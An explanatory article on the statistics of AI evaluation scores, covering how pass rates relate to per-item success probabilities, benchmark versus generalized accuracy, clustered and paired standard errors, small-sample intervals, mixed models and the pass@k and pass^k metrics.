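# What averages in AI evaluation show about samples, single items and general capabilities

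## What an evaluation average summarises and which claims are drawn from it

In an AI evaluation, somebody gives a model a set of questions or tasks and marks the answers by a fixed rule. The published result is usually an average, most often a pass rate ("the model scored 60%"). Researchers also publish the average agreement between people who label data, or the points a system loses when they switch off one of its parts. Some readers use these figures to rank two models and others to decide whether to trust a particular answer, but a single average rarely serves both purposes.

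### Items, attempts and the results table

An *item* is one question, task or prompt in the evaluation. An *attempt* is one answer the model generates to an item. The *grader* decides whether the attempt passes, and may be a line of code that compares two strings, a second model, or a person. The *setup* is everything the evaluator holds constant during a run: the prompt, the tools, the settings that control randomness in the model's output, the scoring rule and the grader. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for item and "trial" for attempt, and divides much of the setup between two "harnesses", one that runs the test and one that lets the model use tools.

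The raw results of an evaluation form a table with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a fail, or the share of passes if the model had several attempts. A model's pass rate is the average of its row.

Two models can have nearly the same average but do better on different tasks. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives the example of OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models of about 70 billion parameters. On 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, they differ by only seven correct answers, but one is ahead on putting adjectives in the right order and the other on logical deduction with three objects. Seeing this requires the results for each item, which most people don't have because evaluators routinely discard them after computing the average, according to *AI Evaluation Should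 Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). The paper's remedy is a public archive, OpenEval, which so far holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

The word "sample" causes a lot of confusion because it is used in three ways. In statistics, a *sample* is a set of things drawn from a larger population, so the sample in an evaluation is the whole set of items that the model faced. Evaluation software often uses the word for a single item. For example, the *Tutorial* for Inspect, the testing framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an evaluation as running on "a dataset of samples". Others use the word for a single answer, as in "1 sample per question" in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). A headline of "500 samples" could therefore mean 500 items with one attempt each, or ten items with fifty attempts each,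 and the second design reveals a good deal about ten items but very little about any others. From here on, "sample" has only its statistical meaning.

### What the average estimates

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. The result in each cell of the table therefore depends on the *item success probability* p_i, the chance that a given model passes item i on one attempt under the setup.

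Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on item i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the score the model would average on that item over endlessly many attempts, and ε_i is the luck of this particular attempt, which averages out to zero. If an attempt can only pass or fail, x_i is simply p_i. Now average over all n items. The luck terms have an expected value of zero, so the expected pass rate is

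(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n

The pass rate estimates the mean of the item success probabilities, even if every p_i is different. But it doesn't determine the individual probabilities, because many different lists of probabilities have the same mean.

An evaluator has to repeat an item to estimate its p_i. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave each model each of their 900 items 50 times, changed only the model's name in the request between models, and estimated p_i as the share of the 50 attempts that the grader marked correct.

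### Ten items and a score of 60%

Suppose the items are ten broken spreadsheets that the model has to repair. Here are three imaginary models, each with a mean of 0.6.

| Model | Items 1–5 | Item 6 | Items 7–10 | Mean of the p_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Split | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If somebody picks one of the ten spreadsheets at random, each of these models has a 0.6 chance of repairing it. But a user normally has a particular spreadsheet, such as number 7.

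With the even model, the user needs no further information about the item. The chance of success is 60%, and the user has to decide whether that is good enough and whether a second try is worth the money. A second try probably is worth it, because two tries succeed 84% of the time if the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a correct repair. With the all-or-nothing model, a second try is worthless. The user needs to know which spreadsheets the model can handle, and it can't handle number 7. With the split model, the user needs to know which half the spreadsheet belongs to. Number 7 is in the weak half, where one try works 30% of the time and two tries 51%. The same model would almost never need a second try on number 2.

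Real models show these patterns in weaker form. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and in the other, models judge whether a logical argument is valid. According to NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, the models were more consistent on each table problem, while the table problems differed more from one another, which is closer to the all-or-nothing pattern. On the logic task, more of the variation came from models answering the same question inconsistently.

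In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 access to a geochemistry simulator and asked it 200 multiple-choice questions. It got 54% right in the main run. They repeated the run three times, and the scores had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the mean) of 4.1 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was therefore not an all-or-nothing model, which would have scored the same every time. An even model with a success probability of 0.54 on every item would show a spread of about 3.5 points, but telling an even model from a moderately uneven one requires item-by-item results, because the total scores of three runs are too few.

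### Four claims that people draw from "60%"

1. **About these items under this setup.** If the model took the same ten items again, it would pass about six. This is a *sample-level claim*, and it needs only the data and an allowance for luck.
2. **About one identified item.** The model has a 60% chance on spreadsheet 7. This *item-level claim* needs the premise that the success probability of item 7 equals the average.
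3. **About similar items that nobody tested.** The model would repair about 60% of other spreadsheets like these. Here the premise is that the ten items are a random draw from the wider population of such spreadsheets, or close enough to one.
4. **About a capability.** The model is moderately good at finding errors in spreadsheets. This *capability claim* needs the premise that success on the items depends on the named ability and not on, say, remembered answers, which is a matter of construct validity (the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that ability).

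Claims about a benchmark's fixed items concern what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, and claims about similar items concern what it calls generalized accuracy. Miller explicitly assumes that the questions are drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. This assumption is left unstated for most published scores.

None of these premises follows from the score. They may well be true, but the evidence for them has to come from repeated attempts, a record of how the items were chosen, or a study of what answering the items requires.

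### From the group to the individual

The unsupported step from the average to spreadsheet 7 is a version of the *ecological fallacy*, the error of inferring facts about individuals from facts about the groups they belong to. Statisticians borrowed the word "ecological" from ecology to describe figures for a whole area or other group, as King (1997) explains in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes a passage in which Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer credit the label to Selvin in 1958 but cite a 1939 article by E. L. Thorndike on the same fallacy.

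Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) used the 1930 US census to examine how illiteracy was related to birthplace among people aged ten and over. In his counts, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was weak but positive, at +0.118 on a scale from −1 to +1. Robinson then correlated percentages for whole areas, as sociologists of the time did when they had no data on individuals. The correlation between the share of foreign-born and the share of illiterates was −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across the Census Bureau's nine large divisions.

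So states with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants were more often illiterate. Both can be true if immigrants settled mainly in states where the native-born were unusually literate. A researcher with only the state figures would have got the sign of the individual correlation wrong. Group figures can also give the right sign but the wrong size. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 among individuals and 0.946 among the nine divisions.

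Robinson explained that in a table of birthplace against literacy for one state, the state's percentages come from the totals at the edges, while the link between the two properties in individuals depends on the cells inside. Many different sets of cells have the same totals. Similarly, a pass rate is the total at the end of a row in the results table divided by the number of items, so different sets of item results can give the same pass rate. The parallel is imperfect because Robinson was concerned with correlations between two properties, while the reader of a pass rate wants one probability. Sociologists also worked from totals because they had nothing else, whereas an evaluator had the cells at some point.

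Robinson's conclusion that group correlations cannot stand in for individual ones is too strong as a rule for all inference from aggregates. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) are more careful in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, which looks at the 1968 presidential election, when the segregationist George Wallace ran as a third candidate. In South Carolina, counties with more Black residents gave Wallace fewer votes, and it was correct to infer that Black voters were less likely to support him. In North Carolina such counties gave him more votes, so the same method would have led to the absurd conclusion that Black voters were more likely to support him.

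The inference is sound when the group is uniform. If everyone in a county belongs to one category of voter, the county's average is that category's average, with no assumption needed. If every item has the same success probability, as in the even model, the average is also the success probability of spreadsheet 7. A mean of exactly 1 or 0 guarantees that the items are uniform, because no p_i can lie above 1 or below 0 to offset the others. An *observed* score of ten out of ten doesn't guarantee this, because the true mean may be below 1; a model with p_i = 0.9 on every item gets a perfect score in about 35% of runs.

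Even when items differ, their average limits the value each one can have. Duncan and Davis first worked out such limits for group data in 1953. They are usually too wide to be useful. With a mean of 0.6 over ten items, item 7 could have any value from 0 to 1. With a mean of 0.95 over ten items, no p_i can be below 0.5, because the total is 9.5 and the other nine items can contribute at most 9. With the same mean over 200 items, any single item could again have any value from 0 to 1.

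### Variance, standard error and confidence interval

A different difficulty with claims about the average itself, on these items or similar ones, is that the run could have produced a different result. *Variance* measures how spread out a set of values is, as the average squared distance from their mean. For a single pass-or-fail attempt with probability p of passing, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and zero when the result is certain.

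The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, over repetitions of the study. Its size depends on what counts as a repetition. If the evaluator reruns the same ten spreadsheets, the standard error is 15.5 percentage points for the even model, 12.2 points for the split model and zero for the all-or-nothing model, which scores 60% every time. If the evaluator instead draws ten *new* spreadsheets from the population, chance also affects which items are chosen. The usual formula for that case, which Miller recommends for pass-or-fail scores, is the square root of s̄(1 − s̄)/n, where s̄ is the pass rate and n is the number of items. For six passes out of ten it gives 15.5 points, whichever of the three models produced them.

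A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions, would capture the true value about 95% of the time. Miller computes it as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, an approximation meant for large numbers of items. With 1,000 items and a score of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the interval runs from 57% to 63%. This range is for the mean, and a model with a success probability of 0.9 on 500 items and 0.3 on the other 500 could produce the same interval even though no item's success probability lies inside it.

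## Accuracy on a fixed set of questions and on questions like them

A confidence interval gives a range for a mean, and the evaluator has to decide which questions that mean covers. A company may want to know how often a model passes the 200 questions in its acceptance test, or how well the model will do on similar questions that customers ask next month. The pass rate from one run can be used as the estimate for both, but the company should be less sure of the estimate for next month's questions.

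*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) defines a separate quantity for each purpose. *Benchmark accuracy* (B) is the model's expected performance on the benchmark's fixed questions, which is the mean of its probabilities of answering each one correctly.

A model's *generalized accuracy*, G, is its average probability of success over all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The pass rate is the natural estimate of both B and G, so readers can rarely tell from a published score which one the evaluator had in mind. The likely error of the estimate differs between the two.

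### Luck in the attempts and luck in the questions

Suppose the model makes K attempts at each of n questions. The distance between its pass rate and G splits into two parts:

pass rate − G = (pass rate − B) + (B − G)

The pass rate differs from B because of luck in the attempts. One attempt at item i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and averaging over n questions with K independent attempts each reduces this to

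(mean of p(1 − p)) / (nK)

B differs from G because these n questions may be easier or harder than the population as a whole. If they are an independent random draw, the variance of B around G is

Var(p) / n

where Var(p) measures how much the success probabilities differ from question to question. The two variances simply add up. Luck averages out to zero on every question, easy or hard, so it has no correlation with the choice of questions.

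The standard error for benchmark accuracy is the square root of the attempts term alone, and the standard error for generalized accuracy is the square root of the sum of the attempts and questions terms. Miller gets the same split from the law of total variance. Wang calls the part from attempts *prediction noise*, the part from questions *data noise*, and the sum *total noise*. Neither standard error includes variation from changes to the setup, such as a different prompt or grader.

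With one attempt per question, the sum simplifies. Var(p) is the mean of p² minus G², and the mean of p(1 − p) is G minus the mean of p². Adding them cancels the mean of p² and leaves G(1 − G)/n. This is why the usual formula gave 15.5 points for all three imaginary spreadsheet models, however unevenly they performed. It also means that an evaluator needs at least two attempts on the same question to separate the two kinds of noise.

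### An example with 200 questions

Take a benchmark of 200 questions and a model whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a distribution that Miller also uses for illustration. Var(p) is then 1/12, and the mean of p(1 − p) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
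| 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.0 |

With enough attempts, the evaluator learns each of the 200 success probabilities almost exactly, and therefore their mean. But another 200 questions from the same population would have a different mean, and the evaluator can learn how different only by adding questions, not by repeating the old ones. If the evaluator runs one attempt on each of 2,000 questions instead of ten on each of 200, the standard error for generalized accuracy falls to 1.1 points. Good questions can be expensive, though. CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts labelled by law students and attorneys, cost an estimated $2 million.

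Miller advises adding attempts until the mean of p(1 − p), divided by K, is much smaller than Var(p). In the example, K has to be well above 2. If a question has a one-word answer, the evaluator can often use the probability that the model assigns to the correct word instead of repeating the question.

Some evaluators try to remove prediction noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's output is, but Miller advises against it. On a true-or-false question, a model at temperature zero always gives the answer it previously favoured, so a success probability of 0.6 becomes 1 and one of 0.4 becomes 0. In the 200-question example, this triples Var(p) from 1/12 to 1/4, and the standard error for generalized accuracy stays at 3.5 points however often the model repeats the test. It can also change the mean score, raising it from 67% to 75% if the success probabilities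 are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise was data noise at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

Running the whole benchmark a few times and comparing the final scores is an inefficient way to measure prediction noise. Wang calculated that, for 100 coin-flip questions and five runs, this estimate has about 500 times the variance of one that uses the five results on each question. So even an evaluator who only cares about the average benefits from having the item records.

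### Questions that come in groups

The term Var(p)/n assumes that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading test, several questions are about the same passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. A hundred questions about ten passages therefore provide less information about reading than a hundred questions about a hundred passages.

*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. Miller's version starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds

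(1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

where s_i and s_j are the scores on two different questions, s̄ is the overall score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs from the same group. If questions about one passage tend to land on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test, they were 1.34 and 0.44 points. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was only as informative as a test with about a ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, which translates each maths problem into many languages, the errors were 1.62 and 0.86 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 0.51 and 0.46, so grouping can matter very little.

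Repeated attempts at one question also form a group. If the evaluator in the example treats all 2,000 answers (200 questions, ten attempts each) as independent, the formula gives 1.1 points, half the correct 2.2. In *evalci*, which describes a software library for such calculations, Chandrahas (2026) attributes Miller's threefold gap to repeated attempts, but the gap came from questions that shared passages.

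None of this applies to benchmark accuracy. The passages and questions are both fixed, so only the attempts vary randomly, and they are independent even when two questions share a passage.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most people look at a score to compare it with another score. If two models took different tests, the variances of their scores add up, and the difference is less certain than either score. If they took the same test, the evaluator can subtract the scores question by question and calculate the standard error from these paired differences. The variance of one difference is

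Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B now stand for the two models' scores on a question, and the covariance Cov(A, B) is positive if they tend to find the same questions hard. An unusually hard set of questions then drags both models down and leaves the difference more or less intact.

Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports an estimated variance of 0.040 between items and only 0.004 between AI systems, so the choice of question mattered much more than the choice of system. Pairing, or comparing systems on the same questions, removes the part of the variation between questions that the systems share.

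Wang gives typical figures for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. "Averaging" means averaging over many attempts per problem. The last column gives the smallest difference that is significant by the conventional test, which means that two equally good models would show a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed |
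|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes the noise from shared difficulty and averaging removes the noise from luck in the attempts, so either one alone helps only moderately. Wang found that prediction noise usually makes up most of what remains after pairing, especially between closely related models. In one comparison of two training runs from the same starting point, on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, prediction noise was about six times the data noise.

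An evaluator can also use these formulas to check beforehand whether a benchmark is large enough. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions, even without any prediction noise. With 198 questions, the smallest difference the evaluator could detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points if each question is attempted once and 7.5 points if each is attempted ten times.

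A reader with only the published averages can't use pairing. Chandrahas compared all 36 pairs of nine models using their reported scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, and notes that a paired analysis would probably have found fewer such cases, but the question-level results weren't public.

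### When the benchmark is small

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the *Central Limit Theorem*, which says that the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this approximation fails on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Such benchmarks are common. For example, a round of the AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, and MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions.

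The failure is clearest at extreme scores. If a model repairs ten spreadsheets out of ten, the estimated standard error of its score is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though an imperfect model can easily repair all ten by luck.

To test the intervals more generally, Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They knew the true accuracy in each one, so they could measure *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Nominal 95% intervals had 92.5% coverage with 100 questions and lower coverage with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers build by repeatedly resampling the questions they have, also had coverage below 95%.

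Two alternatives came close to 95% even on the smallest sets. The *Wilson interval* is a formula from 1927 that pulls the centre of the interval towards 50% and never leaves the range from 0 to 100%. The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S passes on N questions, its updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), a standard curve on the range from 0 to 1, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. For the spreadsheets the three methods give:

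| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 30–90% | 31–83% | 31–83% |
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 72–100% |

On small sets of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups reached its nominal coverage; Miller's clustered formula did not. For paired comparisons on small sets, all the non-Bayesian methods fell short, including Miller's paired formula. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that models the pairing because it can give narrower intervals, but they consider one that ignores the pairing a reasonable and simpler alternative.

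The simulations favored the Bayesian methods by drawing the true accuracies from the same distribution that these methods use as their prior. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. The researchers agree with defenders of the normal approximation that it works when its assumptions hold, but they argue that nobody knows in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives take a few lines of code and are no worse on large benchmarks.

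This is good advice and easy to follow. But with 100 questions the shortfall is equivalent to an interval about 10% too narrow, whereas ignoring the shared passages in DROP makes the interval three times too narrow. A Wilson interval also still treats the questions as independent draws from a population.

### NIST's comparison of 22 models

Keller and colleagues applied these ideas to 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology; BIG-Bench Hard; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test. On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave about the same estimated accuracy for each model but different intervals. The simplest method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, produced intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the formula accounts for chance in choosing the questions even though the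 questions are fixed. The same intervals were valid for generalized accuracy.

As a result, NIST warns, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In an extreme example from Wang, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answer every time it sees a question. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and which questions each gets right is a matter of chance. The second model is certainly better on these 100 questions, by two. But the standard error of the difference on similar questions is about 7 points, so the result is almost useless for predicting which model would do better on a new set.

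Separating the two kinds of variation also helps an evaluator decide whether to add questions or repeat attempts. "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies", the two BIG-Bench Hard tasks with averages of roughly 83%, have about the same total variance for a single attempt (0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14), so the task with more variation between questions must have less within them. Questions differ more in "Penguins in a Table", so an evaluator who cares about generalized accuracy should look for additional problems. In "Formal Fallacies", repeated attempts remove a larger share of the noise.

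### What a mixed model adds and what it assumes

NIST's preferred tool is the *generalized linear mixed model*, or GLMM. In its simplest form for this purpose, it describes the chance p_mi that model m passes question i as

log(p_mi / (1 − p_mi)) = a_m + b_i

where a_m is the ability of the model and b_i the easiness of the question. The logarithm keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. A question with b_i = 1 raises one model's chance from 50% to 73% and a better model's from 90% to 96%.

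The a_m are *fixed effects*, separate unknown numbers with no assumed relation to one another. The b_i are *random effects*, which the method treats as draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean of zero, whose width it estimates. A statistical model with both kinds of effect is called "mixed". Generalized accuracy is the average of p_mi over the whole distribution, including questions that nobody has written.

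A plain average uses only one model's row of the results table. The GLMM uses all 22 rows to estimate how hard each question is and how widely the difficulties vary, and relies on the assumed bell curve for the rest. In NIST's analysis, the GLMM gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. Its difficulty estimates also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

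The extra precision depends on several assumptions, including a bell curve. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), which compares models' accuracy in English and in other languages, assumes one for its items, languages and model families. Real benchmarks may contain questions that every model always fails. Wang suggests giving these a success probability of exactly zero, which no finite b_i can produce.

The simple equation also assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. OpenBuddy and Smaug violate this assumption because they have opposite strengths on adjective order and logical deduction. A larger GLMM can account for such differences. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one to 29,923 results from nine benchmarks, with terms for models that do unusually well on one benchmark and for models that suit a particular scaffold (the software through which a model acts).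 Attempts at the same question must also be independent, and so must the questions, unless the equation has a term for their group.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that Miller's paired and clustered formulas are special cases of one model with random effects. It also reports that its first attempt to specify such a model for six LLMs went wrong. NIST accordingly claims the gain in precision only for a "well specified" GLMM, and notes that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions. Those checks can show that the questions' difficulties don't follow a bell curve, but not that the questions came from the population the evaluator cares about.

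### Are benchmark questions a random draw?

The case for reporting generalized accuracy depends on four premises:

1. Readers of the score want to know about questions beyond those in the benchmark.
2. There is a population of such questions, definite enough for accuracy on it to have a value.
3. The benchmark's questions, or the groups they come in, are independent random draws from this population.
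4. The model has no special advantage on the questions in the benchmark, such as having seen them in training.

If all four hold, the pass rate estimates the quantity that readers want, and the standard errors above describe its uncertainty.

Wang defends the first premise by arguing that hardly anyone cares about a particular set of test questions for its own sake. The exceptions are cases like a driving test with published questions, or a famous open problem whose solution would matter even if the model solved nothing else. Wang therefore calls the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, incorrect because they include only prediction noise. That is too harsh if the intervals are meant for those fixed tasks, since prediction noise is then the right thing to measure. But they are too narrow for readers who want to know about other command-line work,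 as most probably do. A company's acceptance test is a more ordinary exception than Wang's, since it consists of questions the company chose because it needs the model to pass them.

Miller explicitly assumes the second and third premises because they let researchers go beyond the specific questions and study the "underlying skill" with well-established statistics. That is a reason to want the premises to be true, but it isn't evidence for them.

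Psychologists had the same dispute decades earlier. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) illustrates the problem with an imaginary brain-imaging study in which people read three nouns and three verbs. The researchers would like to report that a brain region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs, but they have only measured a stronger response to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". If the analysis treats people as a random sample but words as fixed, it supports only the claim about these six words. Edmund Coleman had raised the problem in the 1960s, and Herbert Clark named it in his 1973 paper *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

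The mistake can be serious. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* simulated tests that ignored one source of variation, and in extreme cases these produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Westfall and colleagues reanalysed several brain-imaging datasets and found that the standard method inflated the test statistics by 50–200% in most of them. They also simulated studies with moderate differences between stimuli. Once the analysis allowed for the choice of stimuli, the apparent strength of the effect fell by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. Extra participants in these studies, like extra attempts in an AI evaluation, make the result more precise for the items used but provide no information about new ones.

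Clark's remedy also had drawbacks. Forster and Dickinson found that his test was very conservative when items differed little, so researchers who used it would miss real effects. Experimenters also don't pick words at random. They often match the nouns and verbs for properties such as length, which already removes much of the variation Clark worried about, just as giving two models the same questions does. Psychologists nevertheless came to assume random sampling as a matter of course. The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* simply states that the stimuli in a study are a random sample of those the researchers could have used.

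Clark's argument shows that researchers have to count the variation between items if they want to generalise to new ones, but it doesn't show that the items are a random draw. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, insist that assuming a random draw means making a factual claim about how the data came about. The abstract of the 2012 version calls inference from convenience samples, which researchers use because they are at hand, "a risky business" that no amount of statistical technique can make safe without a deep understanding of where the data came from.

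By that standard, the third premise, taken literally, is false for most benchmarks. More than 60 mathematicians helped create the roughly 300 problems in FrontierMath, but nobody had a list of all research-level mathematics problems to sample from at random. The premise is more plausible if the population is the questions that the same people would have produced with the same instructions and filters. Wang seems to mean something like this by another "equally good" set of questions. The standard error for generalized accuracy is then about right, but for a narrower population than many readers assume. A company with unusual spreadsheets can use it to estimate how much the score might change if the benchmark's makers wrote another batch of questions, but the company's own spreadsheets may differ from both batches.

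For questions from elsewhere, the interval for generalized accuracy is therefore best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty. The interval can also be too wide, because a set whose makers spread their questions over all the relevant topics may represent the population better than a random sample would. And if a test asks for the capitals of all 50 US states, there are no further questions of that kind, so benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are the same.

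An evaluator can sometimes draw questions at random from a definite population instead of assuming that they are a random sample. For example, a company can draw 200 requests at random from last year's support log. The remaining uncertainty is whether next year's customers will ask for the same things.

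## What repeated attempts reveal that a pass rate does not

Suppose the company runs a model once on each of the 200 requests from its support log, and the model handles half of them correctly. This gives the company a reasonable estimate of how often the model will succeed on such requests. But one attempt per request can't show whether the model would fail on the same hundred or a largely different hundred if all 200 came in again.

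### What the mean alone guarantees

In this example, the even model has p_i = 0.5 on every item, the all-or-nothing model has 1 on half the items and 0 on the rest, and a third, *spread* model has probabilities distributed evenly between 0 and 1. All three have a mean of 0.5. If the evaluator draws items at random and tries each one once, all three models pass about half of them, and using a million items instead of a thousand would not help tell the models apart. With one attempt per item, the evaluator can estimate the mean of the p_i but learns nothing else about their distribution without other information about the items, such as their topics.

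The mean does set some limits. If the true mean is 80%, at least 60% of the items have a p_i above one half. To see why, let f be the share of items above one half. These items contribute at most 1 each and the others at most 1/2, so the mean is at most

f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2

A model with a mean success rate of 80% must solve at least 60% of the items more than half the time. A model that always solves 60% of the items and solves each of the rest exactly half the time is at this limit. In general, a mean of m guarantees a share of at least 2m − 1, so a mean of 50% does not guarantee that the model solves any item more than half the time.

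An observed score of 80% guarantees less than a true average of 80%. With 200 questions and one attempt each, the confidence interval for the average on similar questions extends down to about 74.5%. An average that low would guarantee only that at least 49% of the questions have a success probability above one half, and it would not identify which ones.

### What each further attempt adds

With two attempts per item, the three models look quite different:

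| Model | Both attempts pass | One passes | Neither passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| All-or-nothing | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Spread | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If a model attempts each item twice, the expected share of items it passes both times is the mean of p_i², where p_i is its probability of passing item i. Subtracting the square of the mean p_i gives the variance of p_i across items, so two attempts per item are enough to separate data noise from prediction noise.

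Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, worked out the general rule. The *k-th moment* of the success probabilities is the mean of p_i^k. An item with success probability p passes c of K attempts with probability

C(K, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(K−c)

where C(K, c) is the number of ways to choose c things from K. Multiplied out, this contains no power of p higher than K. The shares of items with 0, 1, … and K passes therefore depend only on the first K moments, so K attempts per item identify those moments and nothing beyond them.

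A model with a success probability of 0.21 on half the items and 0.79 on the other half has the same first three moments as the spread model (with unrounded values). Three attempts per item therefore can't tell the two apart, however many items there are, even though only the spread model has items that it almost never solves. A fourth attempt begins to separate them. The spread model passes exactly two of four attempts on 20% of items, compared with 17% for the other model.

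Tian and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any method can recover the distribution. They measure error as the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. With K attempts per item, the expected error in the worst case is more than 1/(4K), no matter how many items are added. For five attempts, that bound is five percentage points.

### At least once, or every time

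Evaluators usually summarise repeated attempts with one of two numbers. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, averaged over items. *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed, averaged in the same way. If the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − mean of (1 − p_i)^k

pass^k = mean of p_i^k

So pass^k is simply the k-th moment. For k = 1 both numbers equal the ordinary pass rate. For k = 8 the three models with a mean of 50% come out as follows:

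| Model | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Spread | 88.9% | 11.1% |

pass@k is the right number if somebody can recognise a correct answer cheaply and wrong answers do no harm. A programmer with a good set of unit tests can generate eight versions of a function and keep one that works. The same goes for an attacker who needs a model to comply with a harmful request only once. It is a poor measure for multiple-choice questions, because somebody who guesses among four options gets a pass@8 of 90%.

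Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. An airline needs its agent to treat customers with the same problem the same way, and it can't give a customer eight answers about a refund and let the customer pick the right one.

pass^k concerns k attempts at the *same* item, which is easy to forget. If eight customers bring eight different problems, drawn at random, the chance that the agent solves them all is 0.5^8, or 0.4%, for each of the three models. A user who makes a single attempt at a random item needs only the ordinary pass rate.

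### Estimating the two numbers

If the model passes c of n attempts at an item, the unbiased estimates for that item are

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

and the evaluator averages them over the items. The fraction in the first formula is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no pass. The fraction in the second is the share of groups that contain only passes. Both need n to be at least k.

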